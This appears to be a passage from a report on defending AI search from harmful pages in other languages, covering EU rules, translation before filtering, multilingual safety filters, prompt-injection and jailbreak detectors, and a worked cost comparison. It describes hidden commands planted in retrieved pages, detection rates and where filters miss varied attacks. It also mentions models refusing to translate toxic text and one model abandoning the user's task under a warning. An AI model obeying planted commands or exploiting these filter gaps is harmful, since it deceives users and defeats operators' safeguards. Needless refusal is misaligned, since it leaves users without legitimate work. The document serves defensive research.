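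The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. These search engines must assess at least once a year whether their service creates serious risks, including to public health and civic debate, and take reasonable measures against them. The assessment must take account of regional and linguistic differences. A company that had tested its safeguards only in English would have trouble showing that it had considered those differences.

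The Act doesn't require a search engine to remove every false claim, and it rules out a general duty to monitor content. It defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites and return results in any format. AI search seems to fit that definition. It is less clear whether a chatbot that searches the web for only some questions does, and which of its users count towards the 45 million.

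### Translating pages before the model reads them

Ranaldi and colleagues propose CrossRAG, which retrieves passages in any language, translates them into English with Google Translate, and gives the model the translations. The model still answers in the user's language.

Adding translation to the same kind of retrieval raised average accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 2.9 for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Command-R. The gains for low-resource languages were between 3.7 and 5.0 points. (Command-R's results are slightly inconsistent, because its overall gain is smaller than its gain in either group of languages.) The models also answered in the correct language more often, and the order of the passages affected them less.

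Translation quality matters. Using GPT-4o as the translator raised accuracy by a further 1.3 to 3.5 points. The operator pays for several translations per question and the user waits for them, but this is far cheaper than translating the whole web in advance.

For the supplement page, translation has advantages and disadvantages:

- A filter that works well only in English can now check the page.
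- The model can compare the seller's claim with the nurse's more easily, because both are in English.
- The nurse loses the advantage that models tend to give a page in the user's language.
- The model may understand the false claim better and repeat it more often.

The CrossRAG experiments used only Wikipedia passages and measured only correct answers, so they don't show which of these effects is largest.

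There is better evidence on whether translation helps filters. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) used comments and posts that people had written in 17 languages and that human readers had labelled as toxic or not. It compared the best combination of a translator and an English filter with the best filter that read the original text.

Filtering with translation worked better than a filter without it in 13 of 16 languages when the filter without translation had not been trained on similar data, but in only three of seven when it had. An operator with good labelled examples in a language may therefore get better results by training a filter on them than by translating.

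Translation helped more in languages with plenty of text and good translators. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that translation helps low-resource languages most, but the study's results suggest the opposite. Translation is therefore a more promising defence for Portuguese, one of the languages tested, than for Amharic. The privacy audit described earlier also found that translating Swahili questions back into English made a filter slightly worse.

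Language models can also refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the filter with nothing to check. Bell and colleagues trained a Llama model for translation, and reviewers then found no refusals in the samples they read. But the training sometimes made toxicity detection worse in low-resource languages.

### Filters trained across languages

A multilingual filter avoids the translation step. Labelling examples in every language would be expensive, so in *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages by training a filter on 13.

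1. They translated one set of harmful questions into all 100 languages.
2. A multilingual model converted the translations into embeddings, which they averaged for each language.
3. They sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages.
4. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group and trained the filter on examples translated into those languages.

The 13 training languages include Finnish but not Portuguese. The table shows the larger version's average F1 on six sets of prompts and replies.

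| Language | Used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 86.3 |
| Slovenian | No | 86.3 |
| Portuguese | No | 85.3 |
| Thai | No | 84.7 |
| Hausa | No | 83.9 |
| Icelandic | No | 82.6 |

The differences are small, and the filter runs more than ten times as fast as large filters, which matters if it has to check several pages for every question. But all the non-English tests are machine translations, so they mostly show that the filter recognises harmful English text after it has been translated. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally occurring text, the larger version scored 57 and the smaller one 69, while DuoGuard, a filter trained for far fewer languages, scored 77. Bansal and Mishra work for Repello AI, an AI security company, and have released only the smaller version.

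Other developers are trying to improve the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) covers 46 languages, including Igbo and Swahili, and pairs harmful examples with similar harmless ones, which should help the filter avoid blocking a page merely because it discusses a dangerous subject. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes filters built for particular regions, such as SEALGuard for Southeast Asia and LionGuard 2 for Singapore. Native speakers checked the training data for CultureGuard, but its score still dropped many points in African languages in the *UbuntuGuard* tests.

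Hidden commands need a different kind of filter. Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026), in *MIPIAD*, built one for English and Bangla that combines two scores:

p = α × score from a language model + (1 − α) × score from short strings of characters

The language model evaluates the text as a whole, while the second part checks for character patterns common in attacks. Together they reached an F1 of 92, compared with 89 for the language model alone.

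The combination's main benefit is fewer false alarms. The language model alone flagged about 53% of harmless texts and the combination about 11%, as calculated from the published scores. If one page in 1,000 were attacked, the combination would still produce about 128 false alarms for every attack it caught.

When the filter flagged a text, the system added a security warning to the model's instructions but still let the model read the text. Across seven models, the warning lowered the average share of successful attacks from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla, with almost no average effect on ordinary tasks. The results varied widely by model. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell from 41% to 11% in English but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla, and the model almost stopped completing the user's task when under attack. The warning made no difference for TigerLLM in Bangla.

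The researchers generated all the attacks from templates and machine-translated the Bangla ones. Real attackers can reword their commands, so these results are probably optimistic.

### Matching text against known attacks

Multilingual embeddings help a harmful page cross between languages, but they can also help a defender recognise it. Alanova and colleagues stored embeddings of 13,811 English attack prompts and compared each new prompt with all of them:

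score = highest cosine similarity between the new prompt and any stored attack

The system blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. It needs no translation or further training, and the operator can add a new attack to the list in one language and catch similar attacks in other languages.

The table shows the share of harmful prompts that the system caught when the researchers allowed it to block at most 1% of harmless ones. The non-English prompts were translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

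| Test set | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same collection as the stored attacks | 26% | 20–23% |
| Another set of standard attack prompts | 92% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench | 23% | 14–21% |
| Aegis 2.0, the most varied set | 3% | 5–6% |

The kind of attack affected detection far more than the language did. Matching caught most prompts that followed a familiar pattern but almost none of the varied ones.

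The paper also reports that the system reduced successful attacks by 96% on the first set. That figure can't come from the 1% setting, because about three-quarters of the harmful prompts got through at that setting. When the system caught 98% of the English prompts in that set, it also blocked 80% of the harmless ones.

A list of known false claims would be more useful for the supplement page than a list of attacks. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) stored English headlines of false claims and tested whether a model could recognise those claims in requests in several languages. Accuracy was above 95% in every language, but someone had already identified all of those claims as false, which nobody has done for claims about a new supplement.

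Similarity also doesn't show whether a text supports or rejects a claim. The Finnish nurse's page is about the same supplement and claim, so it could match a stored falsehood as closely as the seller's page does. A second model would have to read both pages to tell which one is the correction.

### Telling the user where a claim comes from

A tool could put a short note beside the answer: "This claim comes from one page in Portuguese, published by a company that sells the product." It could add the original sentence and a Finnish translation, so the woman could see whether the answer had left out a "may". These additions would give her information missing from the fluent Finnish answer without removing any good pages from the search.

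A note that a source is in another language must be visible without a click, because people rarely check citations. Even irrelevant citations can raise trust, so a footnote saying "Portuguese source" might make the answer look better researched. The experiments on citations and trust didn't include a clearer note, so its effect is unknown.

Warnings also lose their effect if they appear too often, and a note on every foreign page would discourage people from using good Portuguese sources. It would make more sense to show a prominent warning only when a serious medical, legal or financial claim depends on a single unfamiliar publisher. The tool would have to identify the publisher correctly, which is difficult if the seller runs the page under the name of an invented patients' association.

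A note could report disagreement between sources too, although the model tested in *X-MADAM-RAG* had trouble finding the claims in ordinary prose.

### A worked comparison

We can use the chain from the beginning to compare two defences. The numbers are invented. Suppose Finnish users ask 101,000 questions for which the only detailed page is in a language other than Finnish or English. The page is harmful for 1,000 of these questions and sound for the other 100,000.

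Without extra defences, the tool retrieves 40% of the pages. The existing filters let through 90% of the harmful pages retrieved and all of the sound ones. Half of the remaining pages shape the answer. This gives 180 harmful answers (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5) and 20,000 good ones.

The first defence is to search only in Finnish and English. Retrieval of harmful pages then falls to 4%, and not to zero, because a few publishers also have an English version of their page. The second is to translate the pages and filter them again. This lowers the share of harmful pages that pass the filter to 45%, but it also lowers the share of sound pages that pass to 97%.

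| Defence | Harmful answers | Good answers from foreign pages | Good answers lost per harmful answer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20,000 | – |
| Search only Finnish and English | 18 | 2,000 | 111 |
| Translate, then filter | 90 | 19,400 | 7 |
| Both | 9 | 1,940 | 106 |

The language restriction prevents more harm but also loses many more good answers. If harmful pages were ten times rarer, both defences would lose ten times as many good answers for each harmful one avoided.

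The operator can use different defenses for different questions, because a false claim about insulin is much worse than a missing answer about a museum's opening hours. It could use the strict rule for questions about replacing a medicine, and translation and filtering for everything else.

The translation result may be too favourable. If the model can use the English version of a harmful page more easily than the original, the share of harmful pages that shape the answer might rise from 50% to 60%, which would mean 108 harmful answers instead of 90.

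### When defences miss the same pages

The last row of the table assumes that the second defence works equally well on the pages that got past the first. The correct calculation for two defences is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

A seller who pays for an English version of a page probably also words it carefully. If the filter passed 80% of such pages instead of 45%, both defences together would leave 16 harmful answers, not 9.

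The error can be much larger when two defences detect the same thing. Suppose that 70 of 100 harmful pages contain hidden commands and 30 contain only a false claim. A command detector and a system that matches pages against known attacks both catch the 70 and miss the 30. Multiplying their 30% miss rates gives 9%, but 30% of the pages get past both, so the second defence adds nothing. A check on medical claims that caught half of the remaining pages would reduce the number to 15, though it might score poorly in a test made up mostly of hidden commands.

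*TRIS* (2026) tries to avoid this by combining three filters that look for different signs of a planted document. The first compares how documents group under different embedding models. The second looks for documents that combine a passage written to get the document retrieved with one written to steer the answer. The third uses a language model to check the documents for consistency.

The design makes sense for deliberately engineered attacks. The supplement page doesn't need such tricks, so it would probably pass the first two filters. Only the consistency check could then catch it, but in a data void there may be no other page that contradicts it.

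An operator can avoid multiplying by running the same pages through the whole system and counting how many harmful claims and good answers reach the user. The test would need to include both plain false claims and hidden commands. It would also need both translations from English and pages originally written in Portuguese, Finnish and smaller languages.
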